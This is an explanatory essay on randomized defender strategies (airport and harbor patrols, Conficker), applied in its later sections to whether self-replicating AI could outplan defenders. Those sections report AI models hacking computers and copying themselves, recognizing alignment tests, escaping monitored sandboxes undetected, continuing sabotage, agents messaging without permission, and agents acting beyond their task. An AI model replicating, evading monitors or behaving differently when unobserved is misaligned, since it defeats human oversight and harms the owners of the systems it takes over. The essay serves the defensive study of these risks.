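A defender can still lead an opponent that watches and plans by committing to act at random with fixed probabilities. The opponent may know the probabilities, as long as it cannot find out the next action. Police and coast guards have scheduled patrols at random for this reason, although nobody can count the attacks that the patrols prevent. Other moves work because the opponent has no good reply to them, even if it sees them coming well in advance.

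### Committing to probabilities

Suppose an inspector can visit a factory that may be breaking safety rules. Each visit lowers the inspector's payoff by 1. The table shows the inspector's payoff first and the factory's second. The numbers come from an abstract game used in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014).

| | Factory cheats | Factory complies |
|---|---|---|
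| Inspector stays away | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Inspector visits | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both sides choose at the same time, the inspector does better by staying away, whatever the factory does. The factory works this out and cheats, so the inspector gets a payoff of 1. An inspector who commits to visiting every day gets 2, because the factory then complies.

The inspector can do even better by visiting at random. If it visits with probability *v*, the factory expects 1 − *v* from cheating and *v* from complying, so it complies when *v* is above one half. The inspector then gets 3 − *v*, which is just under 2.5 if *v* is just over one half.

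The factory complies only because it knows the probability of a visit, so the inspector benefits from publishing it. But the inspector must keep the chosen days secret. The inspector must also keep visiting even though the factory is already complying and each visit costs 1. Kydland and Prescott's government faced the same temptation to abandon its announced policy over the levees.

Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved that this kind of leadership is generally an advantage in two-player games where each player has a finite number of actions. The leader can commit to any probabilities over its actions, and the follower sees them and chooses a best response. The leader does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium, because it could always announce the probabilities it would have used there.

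When the follower has several equally good responses, the leader can usually adjust its probabilities slightly so that the follower prefers the one the leader wants, as the inspector does by visiting on slightly more than half the days. In the rare games where no adjustment works, the follower could choose a response that leaves the leader worse off than in its best Nash equilibrium.

A leader that must commit to a single action has no such guarantee, and in rock-paper-scissors it would lose every round. A single action can sometimes be the best commitment, but according to *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016), that action is then already part of a Nash equilibrium, unless the game has coincidental ties. For example, visiting every day cannot be the inspector's best commitment, because the inspector would rather skip some visits and can do so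 without changing the factory's response. Firm A could gain from a fixed output of 60 only because it could choose from a continuous range of outputs and B responded to every small change.

Random commitments are also more reliable than commitments to a single action when the follower observes the leader imperfectly. Korzhyk and colleagues describe a debate that began in 1995, when the economist Kyle Bagwell questioned whether committing to a single action has any value in that case. Later work showed that a leader who commits to probabilities keeps its advantage.

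### When the defender cannot tell whether anyone is watching

An attacker may be unable to study a defender's patrols, or may not bother to. The defender then has to choose between a Stackelberg strategy, which assumes the attacker has watched the patrols, and a Nash strategy, which assumes it has not.

In the earlier example with one guard and two sites, the defender's best strategy is to guard site 1 three quarters of the time, whether or not the attacker can watch. The defender does better if the attacker watches, losing 0.5 on average. If the attacker cannot watch, it picks each site half the time in the Nash equilibrium, and the defender loses 1.

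Korzhyk and colleagues, building on a 2010 paper by Yin and others, proved that the two strategies agree in a large class of security games. Every Stackelberg strategy for the defender is also a Nash strategy if two conditions hold:

- The attacker strikes only one target.
- A guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group.

Patrols at Los Angeles airport meet the second condition, because each covers one place at a time, but US air marshals do not, because they have to fly complete tours. A marshal could in principle pose as an ordinary passenger on one leg, but this would work only if attackers believed the marshal would not intervene in a hijacking.

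To see how often the strategies differ when the second condition does not hold, Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random games for each of many settings. With a single attack, the Stackelberg strategy failed to be a Nash strategy in fewer than 6% of games. With two or three simultaneous attacks, it failed much more often.

One of their examples has three targets, one guard and an attacker that can strike two targets at once.

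| | Defender's payoff if guarded / unguarded | Attacker's payoff if guarded / unguarded |
|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | 0 / −2 | 5 / 6 |
| Target 2 | −9 / −10 | 2 / 4 |
| Target 3 | 0 / −1 | 1 / 3 |

The attacker always strikes target 1. If it can see the defender's probabilities, the defender should guard target 2 half the time, which is just enough to send the second attack to target 3, and the defender loses 2 in total. If the attacker can't see the probabilities, guarding target 2 doesn't deter it and would reduce the damage there only from 10 to 9. The defender therefore guards target 1, the attacker strikes targets 1 and 2, and the defender loses 10.

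Deterrence therefore requires that the attacker can observe the defender's strategy, and a defender facing several attacks at once needs to know whether the attacker can. Korzhyk and colleagues propose modeling the defender's uncertainty about this as a probability. A strategy that is best in both the Stackelberg and Nash senses remains an equilibrium strategy whatever that probability is. They leave the harder cases to future research.

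### Random patrols at airports and harbors

Los Angeles airport had six inbound roads and eight terminals, and too few officers and dogs to cover them all, according to an interview in Airport Technology's *Game theory at Los Angeles Airport*. In August 2007, the airport police began using a program called ARMOR to choose where to put road checkpoints and send dog patrols. *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, by Pita, Jain and colleagues, explains that the program solves a leader-follower game with several types of attacker, then draws each schedule at random from the resulting probabilities. This gives important places more protection while keeping the next patrol unpredictable.

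The old system was easy to predict. Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010), in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*, report that the police used to set up one checkpoint a day, leave it in place all day and rotate its location in a fixed, repeating sequence.

Taylor and colleagues compared ARMOR with a schedule that treated every terminal equally. In their model, three dog teams scheduled by ARMOR protected the airport better than six teams on the equal schedule. The comparison assumes that attackers have the preferences security experts attributed to them and respond perfectly, so it measures the schedule's quality within the model.

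Evidence from the airport itself is much weaker. In January 2009, officers at checkpoints found firearms in seven stops, including more than 20 guns in one vehicle. Taylor and colleagues call this encouraging, but there is no comparable figure from before ARMOR, and a driver with a gun is not necessarily planning an attack. The police had also received more money and were running several checkpoints at once, which would have led to more finds under any schedule.

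Deterrence is even harder to measure, because it consists of attacks that people decided not to make. Researchers could switch the program off on randomly chosen days and compare the results, but Taylor and colleagues consider this impractical and possibly unethical. Attacks are also so rare that such a trial might show nothing for years.

The US Coast Guard began using a related program, PROTECT, in Boston in April 2011. It randomizes when each patrol starts, which parts of the harbor the boat visits and what the crew does there. An, Shieh and colleagues (2012), in *PROTECT*, compared patrols before and after the change. Before it, crews made many visits on one day of the week and few on another, and the most valuable areas did not consistently get the most attention. Afterward, the weekly pattern disappeared and the valuable areas received more visits throughout the week.

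These records show that the patrols became less predictable. A Coast Guard team that plays terrorists also judged that deterrence had improved, and crews began reporting illicit activity, which they had not documented before. But the crews also received better guidance on how to patrol over the same period, and An and colleagues had no comparison port, so it is unclear how much the program contributed. The Coast Guard considered it a success and extended it to New York in 2012 and then to Los Angeles and Long Beach, according to The Maritime Executive's *USC Engineered AntiTerrorism System Deployed at Ports of Los Angeles*.

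People judge randomness poorly. During a 60-day test in Boston, no patrol started at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m., and the users asked whether the program was broken. If a program picks one of 24 hours at random each day, the chance that it never picks a given hour in 60 days is (23/24)⁶⁰, or about 8%, so on average about two of the 24 hours should be missing. A person writing the schedule by hand would probably have filled those gaps, making the patrols easier to predict.

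### Planning for attackers who make mistakes

ARMOR assumes that attackers always choose the best target. PROTECT uses a *quantal response* model instead, in which attackers usually prefer better targets but sometimes choose worse ones. If attacking target *i* is worth *U*ᵢ to the attacker, the probability of an attack there is

e^(*λU*ᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(*λU*ⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the targets. If *λ* is zero, the attacker picks at random. As *λ* grows, the attacker comes closer to always picking the best target.

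In the two-site example, the defender's best schedule depends on which attacker it expects. The values below are new calculations from the formula.

| Chance of guarding site 1 | Loss against a perfectly rational attacker | Loss against an attacker with *λ* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Just under 0.75, best against perfect rationality | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.63, best against *λ* = 1.5 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

The first schedule makes the two sites almost equally attractive. A perfectly rational attacker still picks site 1, but one that makes mistakes picks site 2, which is usually unguarded, almost half the time. The second schedule makes site 1 clearly more attractive, so fewer attackers pick site 2. With the second schedule, the defender loses 0.09 less against the error-prone attacker but 0.24 more against a perfectly rational one.

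For Boston, Coast Guard experts and researchers chose 0.5 to 4 as a plausible range for *λ*, and the program uses 1.5. In simulations by An and colleagues, planning for 1.5 did better across the whole range than planning for a perfectly rational attacker. It also did better when crews didn't follow the schedule exactly. The advantage depends on the attacker making roughly the kinds of mistakes the model predicts.

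Experiments with people offer some support for both approaches. Taylor and colleagues describe a game, used as a stand-in for planning an attack on an airport terminal, in which volunteers played attackers trying to take gold guarded by pirates. The volunteers were paid according to how well they did. The researchers varied the payoffs and how much of the defense the volunteers could see, from nothing to everything. Schedules that assumed perfectly rational attackers beat uniformly random ones under every condition, often by a large margin. Newer schedules designed to exploit human mistakes did better still against some players. An and colleagues cite a separate 2011 study by Yang and others in which quantal response predicted volunteers' choices in security games better than competing models.

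Unlike the volunteers, terrorists may have months to prepare. Schedules that exploit human mistakes might also do worse against an opponent that makes fewer mistakes, as the second row of the table suggests.

### How Conficker's creators responded to a blockade

Conficker was a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. It began spreading in November 2008 through a flaw in Microsoft Windows and infected millions of machines. Each day, the early versions used a formula to generate 250 internet domain names, then tried to contact those addresses for instructions. According to *Cyber Security Community Joins Forces to Defeat Conficker Worm*, whoever wrote the worm needed to register only one of the day's names to take control of the infected machines.

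Security researchers extracted the formula from the worm's code, which let them calculate future names and register them first. Two versions of the worm together produced 500 names a day, and Microsoft's *The story of Conficker* (2009) notes that registering them commercially would have cost thousands of dollars a day. ICANN, which coordinates domain names, agreed to waive its fees. The main account of what followed is The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review for the US government that draws on interviews with 15 members of the coalition fighting the worm.

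The coalition had already secured every name for the next ten days when it announced itself on February 12, 2009. Within days, researchers found a version of the worm that could receive updates without contacting any of the listed domains. Within weeks, another version followed that would generate 50,000 names a day from April 1, 200 times as many as before, across more than 100 top-level domains (endings such as .com or a country's code). Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009) gives the same daily number and counts 110 top-level domains. The new version also let infected computers pass updates directly to each other.

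The longer list was harder to block but less useful to its creator. Each computer tried only 500 of the 50,000 names. If each picked its names at random, one registered name would reach about 1% of the computers in a day, and reaching half of them would take about 69. Some coalition members thought the list was mainly a distraction, meant to exhaust them while the worm spread updates from machine to machine.

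The coalition had less than three weeks to get registries around the world to cooperate. It had already made two mistakes in March, when it missed names on the old list and more machines upgraded to the new version. On April 1, it blocked every name and nothing happened. A week later, however, the worm's creator got around the block by using the direct connections between computers to install software that sent spam and sold fake antivirus programs.

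The Rendon Group concludes that the worm's creator was watching the defenders and adapting to them. People did all of this planning, and the worm only followed its code. Unlike their creator, the copies that missed the update were as predictable as a tumor. They kept generating the old lists, so the coalition could register the names on them months in advance.

### What to announce and what to hide

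The coalition's announcement may have helped the worm's creator, but silence would probably not have delayed the creator for long, because anyone who tried to register one of that day's domain names would have found it taken. Secrecy could have protected the coalition's next moves, but by late March its mailing list had at least 300 members, some of whom worried that the creator was reading it.

ARMOR's users took the opposite approach to publicity. Television stations and newspapers covered the program, and Taylor and colleagues argue that this did not weaken it, because the schedules are already designed for attackers who have studied the patrols. Publicity might even help by reaching attackers who would not have watched the patrols. The police still had to keep each day's draw secret, because an attacker who learned it could go where the patrols were not.

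The draw also has to be unpredictable. Anyone with the formula could calculate Conficker's domain names, even though they looked random. A patrol schedule would have the same weakness if an attacker obtained the program that generates it and the program's starting number.

A defender can therefore safely publish its probabilities if they are the best ones against an informed attacker. Secrecy is more valuable for a defense that fails once the opponent knows about it, such as a trap. Secrecy is a poor basis for deterrence, because a hidden guard may catch an attacker but cannot discourage one who does not know such guards exist.

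### Moves that work even when foreseen

Some moves work without secrecy, randomness or mistakes by the opponent. Containing the tumor in the two-drug example is one of them, because the physician gets a payoff of 6 even if the cells can plan.

*Distributed Containment of a Compromised Agent through Repulsive Cages* (Petruzziello, Fioravanti and Oliva, 2026) applies this idea to a hijacked drone. The attacker controls where the drone tries to fly but cannot switch off its automatic collision avoidance. Other drones position themselves so that the collision avoidance pushes the hijacked drone back toward a permitted area.

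A simplified version on a straight line shows how this can work against every possible command. Suppose the permitted area runs from −3 to 3, the drone is at 2, and the attacker can move it by up to 2 in either direction. Without a push from the other drones, it could reach 4. If they push it back by 1, it will end up between −1 and 3, whatever the attacker does. Any push between 1 and 3 would keep it inside. No push would be enough if the attacker's range of movement were wider than the permitted area.

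The defenders do not have to predict the attacker's command, and the attacker gains nothing by seeing their formation first. But the method depends on the collision avoidance staying intact, and Petruzziello and colleagues have tested it only in simulations.

Both sides used moves of this kind in the Conficker case. The worm's creator used encryption to stop anyone who captured a domain from taking over the infected machines. The defenders knew about the encryption, but that did not give them the key. Some experts thought a determined group could still have found a way around the encryption.

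Microsoft had released a patch for the Windows flaw in October 2008, about a month before the worm appeared. It closed that route into a computer even though the worm's creator could read about the patch. Yet one security firm estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009. By then, the worm's second version could also spread by guessing weak passwords and through infected USB drives.

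## Could a self-replicating AI anticipate its defenders?

Present AI models have some of the abilities needed to anticipate defenders, but nobody has shown that they could plan against one for months. In tests, models have broken into poorly protected computers, copied themselves there and repeated the process. Models also detect signs that someone may be testing them, and some programs can exploit opponents in simple games. Nobody has publicly documented a population of AI copies that sustains itself outside a test.

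Conficker's copies followed fixed code, and a person did the planning. An AI replicator is an AI system that can copy itself to new computers and keep running without its developer's permission. Each copy might be able to plan for itself.

### What a replicator would need

A replicator would need a copy of its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but many leading companies keep their best models' weights private, so a replicator built on one of those models would have to steal them. It would also need a harness, which is the software that lets a model run commands and use tools, and computers powerful enough to run both. It could pay for the computers or break into them. To persist, it would have to replace the copies that defenders shut down.

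METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, described this danger in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), a year after it introduced the term "autonomous replication and adaptation." It examined how AI agents might get money and computing power, and found no decisive barrier to large-scale replication. It also thought that authorities probably could not practically shut down hidden groups of copies. Even so, according to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, METR gave lower priority to a test threshold specific to replication and concentrated on more general abilities, such as adapting to new circumstances.

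Earning money may not require much intelligence. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes software agents that rent servers and start copies of themselves, guided only by economic settings that each copy inherits. The researchers ran the software on replicas of the Bitcoin network and the market for rented servers, before any full-scale live deployment.

According to *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a self-replicating AI persists only if new copies appear faster than defenders take old ones down. A tumor meets the same condition when its cells divide faster than they die. If the number of copies would double every three days without intervention, defenders would have to remove about 21% of them every day to stop the growth. If they removed 15% a day, the population would still double about every ten days.

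### From separate skills to working copies

In 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested many of these skills separately with *RepliBench*, a benchmark of 86 tasks in 20 families. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the families. However, the score counts a success if any of ten attempts works, so a model that completes a task only 7% of the time would score above 50%. AISI found that models were good at obtaining computing power but struggled to copy themselves onto it, keep their access, and pass the identity checks that some providers require. It concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

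In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested the steps together. They told models to break into a computer, install a language model there and get it running. An attempt succeeded if the installed model answered requests. The table gives results for two families of private models. These models could not copy their own weights, so they installed an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B, instead.

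| Model | Released | Attempts that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |

Some open-weight models did copy themselves. Excluding attempts in which the model refused, Qwen3.6-27B, which needs only one data-center processor, succeeded 33% of the time, and the larger Qwen3.5-122B succeeded 19% of the time. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 attempts, so it produced a working copy in only 7% of all attempts.

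The copies could then attack further computers. Qwen3.5-122B's success rate was 9% at the second step and 6% at the third. The targets had different flaws, so the lower rates may not mean the copies were worse than the original. At a 6% success rate, a copy would need about 17 attempts on average to produce one successor. If defenders usually removed copies before they had made that many attempts, the population would shrink.

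In a separate demonstration, Air and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on a machine in Canada. Copies of it then spread through computers in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no further human help. But the researchers had given each computer an easily exploited flaw and no defenses. The experiment shows that a model can repeat the whole cycle of breaking in and copying itself, but not how it would cope with someone trying to stop it.

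*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) reports a test of a worm on an isolated network of different kinds of machines. The worm ran its AI model on the processors of the computers it infected, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 467*. Individual attacks often failed, but other copies could keep trying until one worked, so the population was more resilient than any single copy.

### Spreading across household devices

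The newest experiments test whether replicators could avoid data centers. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) describe experiments at the AI company Anthropic with smaller open-weight models. They split one model across 15 Android TV boxes and placed an AI worm on a simulated network of eight Android devices. Only one of the open-weight models they tested, GLM-5.2, completed the whole copying cycle. It reached all eight devices in four of five trials.

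Smaller models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them. Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. They expect such a replicator to spread slowly, doubling in number over days, but to be hard to stop because it would have no central point to switch off.

*Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (The Dispute Index, 2026) describes the test's limits. The simulated devices required no login, so Zhou and Freeman treat the result as an upper bound on real-world success. The devices were also too small to run GLM-5.2, so the model directing the copying ran on a separate server, and defenders could have stopped this worm by shutting that server down.

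Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system Rocky Linux, argues that the experiment was "engineered to succeed". *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports the objection that the researchers' own software launched the models and their instructions told them to spread. These are good reasons not to treat the result as evidence that a model would start replicating unprompted. They matter less if a criminal releases the worm, because a criminal could also launch it and tell it to spread. Zhou and Freeman themselves write: "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*).

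### What has happened outside tests

According to Sourbut's *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (2026), as of October 2026 AI agents had broken into other people's systems and out of the restricted environments meant to hold them, but a full escape was still hypothetical. A news report on Air and colleagues' experiment is titled *‘No one has done this in the wild’*. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) found no sustained replication even in tests with realistic obstacles, though it considered only two studies from 2025 on this question.

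A hidden population might escape notice for a while, so a lack of reports does not prove that none exists. But it would have to keep using computing power that somebody owns, which gives people a chance to notice it.

A replicator would also need coordination, which AI agents have shown in real incidents. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites*, describes agents, apparently OpenAI's, that exchanged messages through public websites without permission. They traded more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites while working on a task about cancer statistics in Iowa. They were allowed to use the web, and there is no report that they copied themselves.

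AISI also lost control of some agents during one of its own cybersecurity evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the agents took sustained action against real people that went beyond their task. AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests, tightened the agents' internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran.

We cannot tell from these incidents how often a model would try to replicate. Xudong Pan of Fudan University and colleagues found that 11 of 32 models copied themselves when given prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed", according to Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026). Such a prompt gives the model much of its motive. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* suggests that a motive could also come from training, because training rewards models for solving a problem by whatever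 means they can find, and more computing power helps with many problems.

### What models can work out about an opponent

Strategic games provide the clearest evidence that programs can model an opponent. Cicero, Meta's program for the negotiation game Diplomacy, ranked in the top 10% of people who played more than one game in an online league in 2022. In Garcia Segura and colleagues' experiments, language models steered other learning models into behavior they could exploit. Dezfouli and colleagues showed that programs can also learn to predict people's simple choices well enough to manipulate them. But in all these cases the rules were fixed, and the programs or their designers had plenty of games or records to learn from. A self-replicating AI would face defenders who could change the rules, and it might get only one attempt.

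Tests of AI models are a more direct example, because the opponent is the person running the test. In AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. Help Net Security reported that Anthropic's own assessment in November 2026 found that the model voiced suspicion of a test more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic said this makes the model's behavior in real use harder to predict.

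Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model that can both deceive people and recognize tests might behave well during a test and differently afterward. This resembles the attacker who poses as a different type while the defender is learning.

The 96% figure alone doesn't measure how well the model can tell a test from real use, because that also depends on how often it suspects a test when there isn't one. Suppose half of all situations are tests. If the model also suspected a test in 90% of real situations, its suspicions would be correct only 52% of the time. If it did so in only 10% of them, its suspicions would be correct 91% of the time. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines whether models can distinguish tests from real use as a separate question from whether they misbehave.

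A model that treated every situation as a possible test, and behaved well for that reason, would be like a factory that follows the rules because an inspector might come on any day. The danger comes from a model that can reliably detect when nobody is checking.

AISI found no unprompted sabotage in tests where models worked as research assistants in a simulated AI company. When researchers placed models partway through an act of sabotage, Mythos Preview continued it 7% of the time, while Opus 4.7 never did. AISI cautions that such results are harder to interpret because models are increasingly aware of being tested.

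Models are also getting better at avoiding notice when told to. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than expected. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest simulated environment without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of the runs, so it succeeded in about 16% of all runs. The monitor saw only the model's actions, and the researchers had turned off the model's usual safeguards.

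### Why planning for months is harder

A model recognizes a test by interpreting clues already in front of it. It needs no memory of earlier encounters and loses nothing by being suspicious. It may have learned that certain details tend to appear in tests, much as yeast evolved to treat caffeine as a sign that a toxin was coming.

To plan against a defender, a replicator would have to predict how the defender would respond to actions the replicator had not yet taken. It might have to give up a chance to spread now to avoid a trap later. It would also have to keep to its plan as conditions changed, and revise the plan if it turned out to be wrong about the defender. A one-off test provides little evidence about these abilities.

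Small mistakes also accumulate. Suppose each copy has a 0.1% chance of revealing itself each day. A single copy would have a 90% chance of staying hidden for 100 days. With 1,000 copies, the chance that all stayed hidden for ten days would be about 1 in 22,000. A replicator could survive losing some copies, but only if those copies did not lead defenders to the rest.

The available evidence fits this. In AISI's tests, the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. METR also assessed the agents that four AI companies used internally in February and March 2026. According to URIBurner's machine-written summary, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small unauthorized operations. But according to a related URIBurner summary (2026), they could not adapt to a systematic shutdown once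 they were discovered, or falsify many different logs without contradictions.

### How a replicator would differ from a tumor

Nobody has observed a contest between a defender and a self-replicating AI that plans, so the right-hand column of this table combines the test results with inference.

| | Tumor | AI replicator |
|---|---|---|
| Moving first | The physician decides when each drug starts | The replicator might choose when to spread, before anyone is looking for it |
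| The leader's foresight | Depends on knowing the tumor's biology | Depends on knowing the model and what its copies have learned since |
| The follower's foresight | None | Enough to complete a series of steps, but unproven over months |
| The follower's model of the leader | None | Some ability to recognize tests, but unproven against an active defender |
| Speed | Resistance spreads over many cell divisions | A copy can change tactics within one session |
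| Coordination | Cell lineages compete | Copies can exchange messages, but might not share a goal |
| Published defense plans | No access | Can read them |

A defender can still move first by fixing flaws and restricting what agents can access before any replicator appears, but once copies are spreading, defenders may spend much of their time reacting. A physician also meets a tumor after it has started to grow, but a tumor does not time its growth to avoid a scan, as a self-replicating AI might time its spread to avoid detection.

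Replicators could also multiply much faster than tumors. In Bozic and colleagues' model, resistant cells grew by 1% a day during treatment, so they doubled in about 70 days. In Air and colleagues' demonstration across several countries, each new copy took less than an hour. A defense that relies on people meeting to discuss each move might be too slow.

Cheap devices might give a replicator many places to hide, but it might run too slowly on them to look far ahead. The model on the 15 TV boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second (a token is a word or part of a word). At that speed, a plan of 1,000 tokens would take 43 minutes and one of 100,000 tokens would take three days.

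The most important difference may be what copies can inherit. In Zhou and Freeman's experiments, small models left notes for later copies. On one setup task, the first generation succeeded 45% of the time and later generations up to 84%. A tumor's adaptations normally die with the patient, but a replicator that survived a trap could describe it to copies that had never encountered it. If those copies used the warning, each trap might work only a few times.

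Copies that can exchange messages will not necessarily cooperate. The agents that used public websites helped each other with tasks, but nobody has shown that copies would hold back, or let defenders shut them down, for the good of the rest. A replicator would also need a way to tell its own messages from false ones that defenders had planted.

Finally, replicators could read about their opponents, whereas a tumor gains nothing when oncologists publish a treatment schedule. AISI publishes explanations of how people oversee AI agents, including its *Technical primer* (2026), and has described the changes it made after its own incident. A model could read such pages, or could have learned from them in training. Publishing them also helps defenders learn from each other, and does little harm if a defense still works when the opponent knows about it.

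### What would help the defender

Identical copies share weaknesses, so a single flaw in a replicator's software could affect all of them. Copies can still behave differently if they have different notes or instructions, or if their choices involve chance. If defenders removed only the copies that were easiest to find, the harder-to-find copies would remain, so natural selection could act on replicators too.

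Defenders who had the same model could run it themselves, which no physician can do with a patient's tumor. They could see how it responded to each defense in thousands of simulated situations before using that defense. This would be easiest with open-weight models, which defenders can download too. With a stolen private model, they would need help from its developer. But defenders might not know what notes the real copies had gathered, and if a replicator acted at random, tests would show how likely each move was but not which one it would make next.

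Replicators would also depend on equipment that belongs to other people. Cloud companies can close accounts, owners can disconnect devices, and payment services can freeze money. Large models are also easy to notice. At one byte per parameter, Qwen3.5-122B would fill about 122 gigabytes and take almost three hours to send over a connection of 100 megabits a second.

Watkins, an expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, argues that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos can't feasibly replicate at present because of the resources it would need. Watkins worries more about criminals who use AI agents to speed up ordinary attacks. Zhou and Freeman answer that small models may become capable enough to replicate without such resources. Both views could be right, because the models that plan best are also the hardest to copy.

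It is uncertain how long these limits will last. In Air and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the target computer in 64% of the attempts it did not refuse, but the agent it assigned to do the copying found the model's files in only 26%. Later models may do much better at such multistep tasks. Claude's success rate in the same experiment rose from 6% to 81% between models released nine months apart, so METR's findings from early 2026 may already understate what the newest agents can do.
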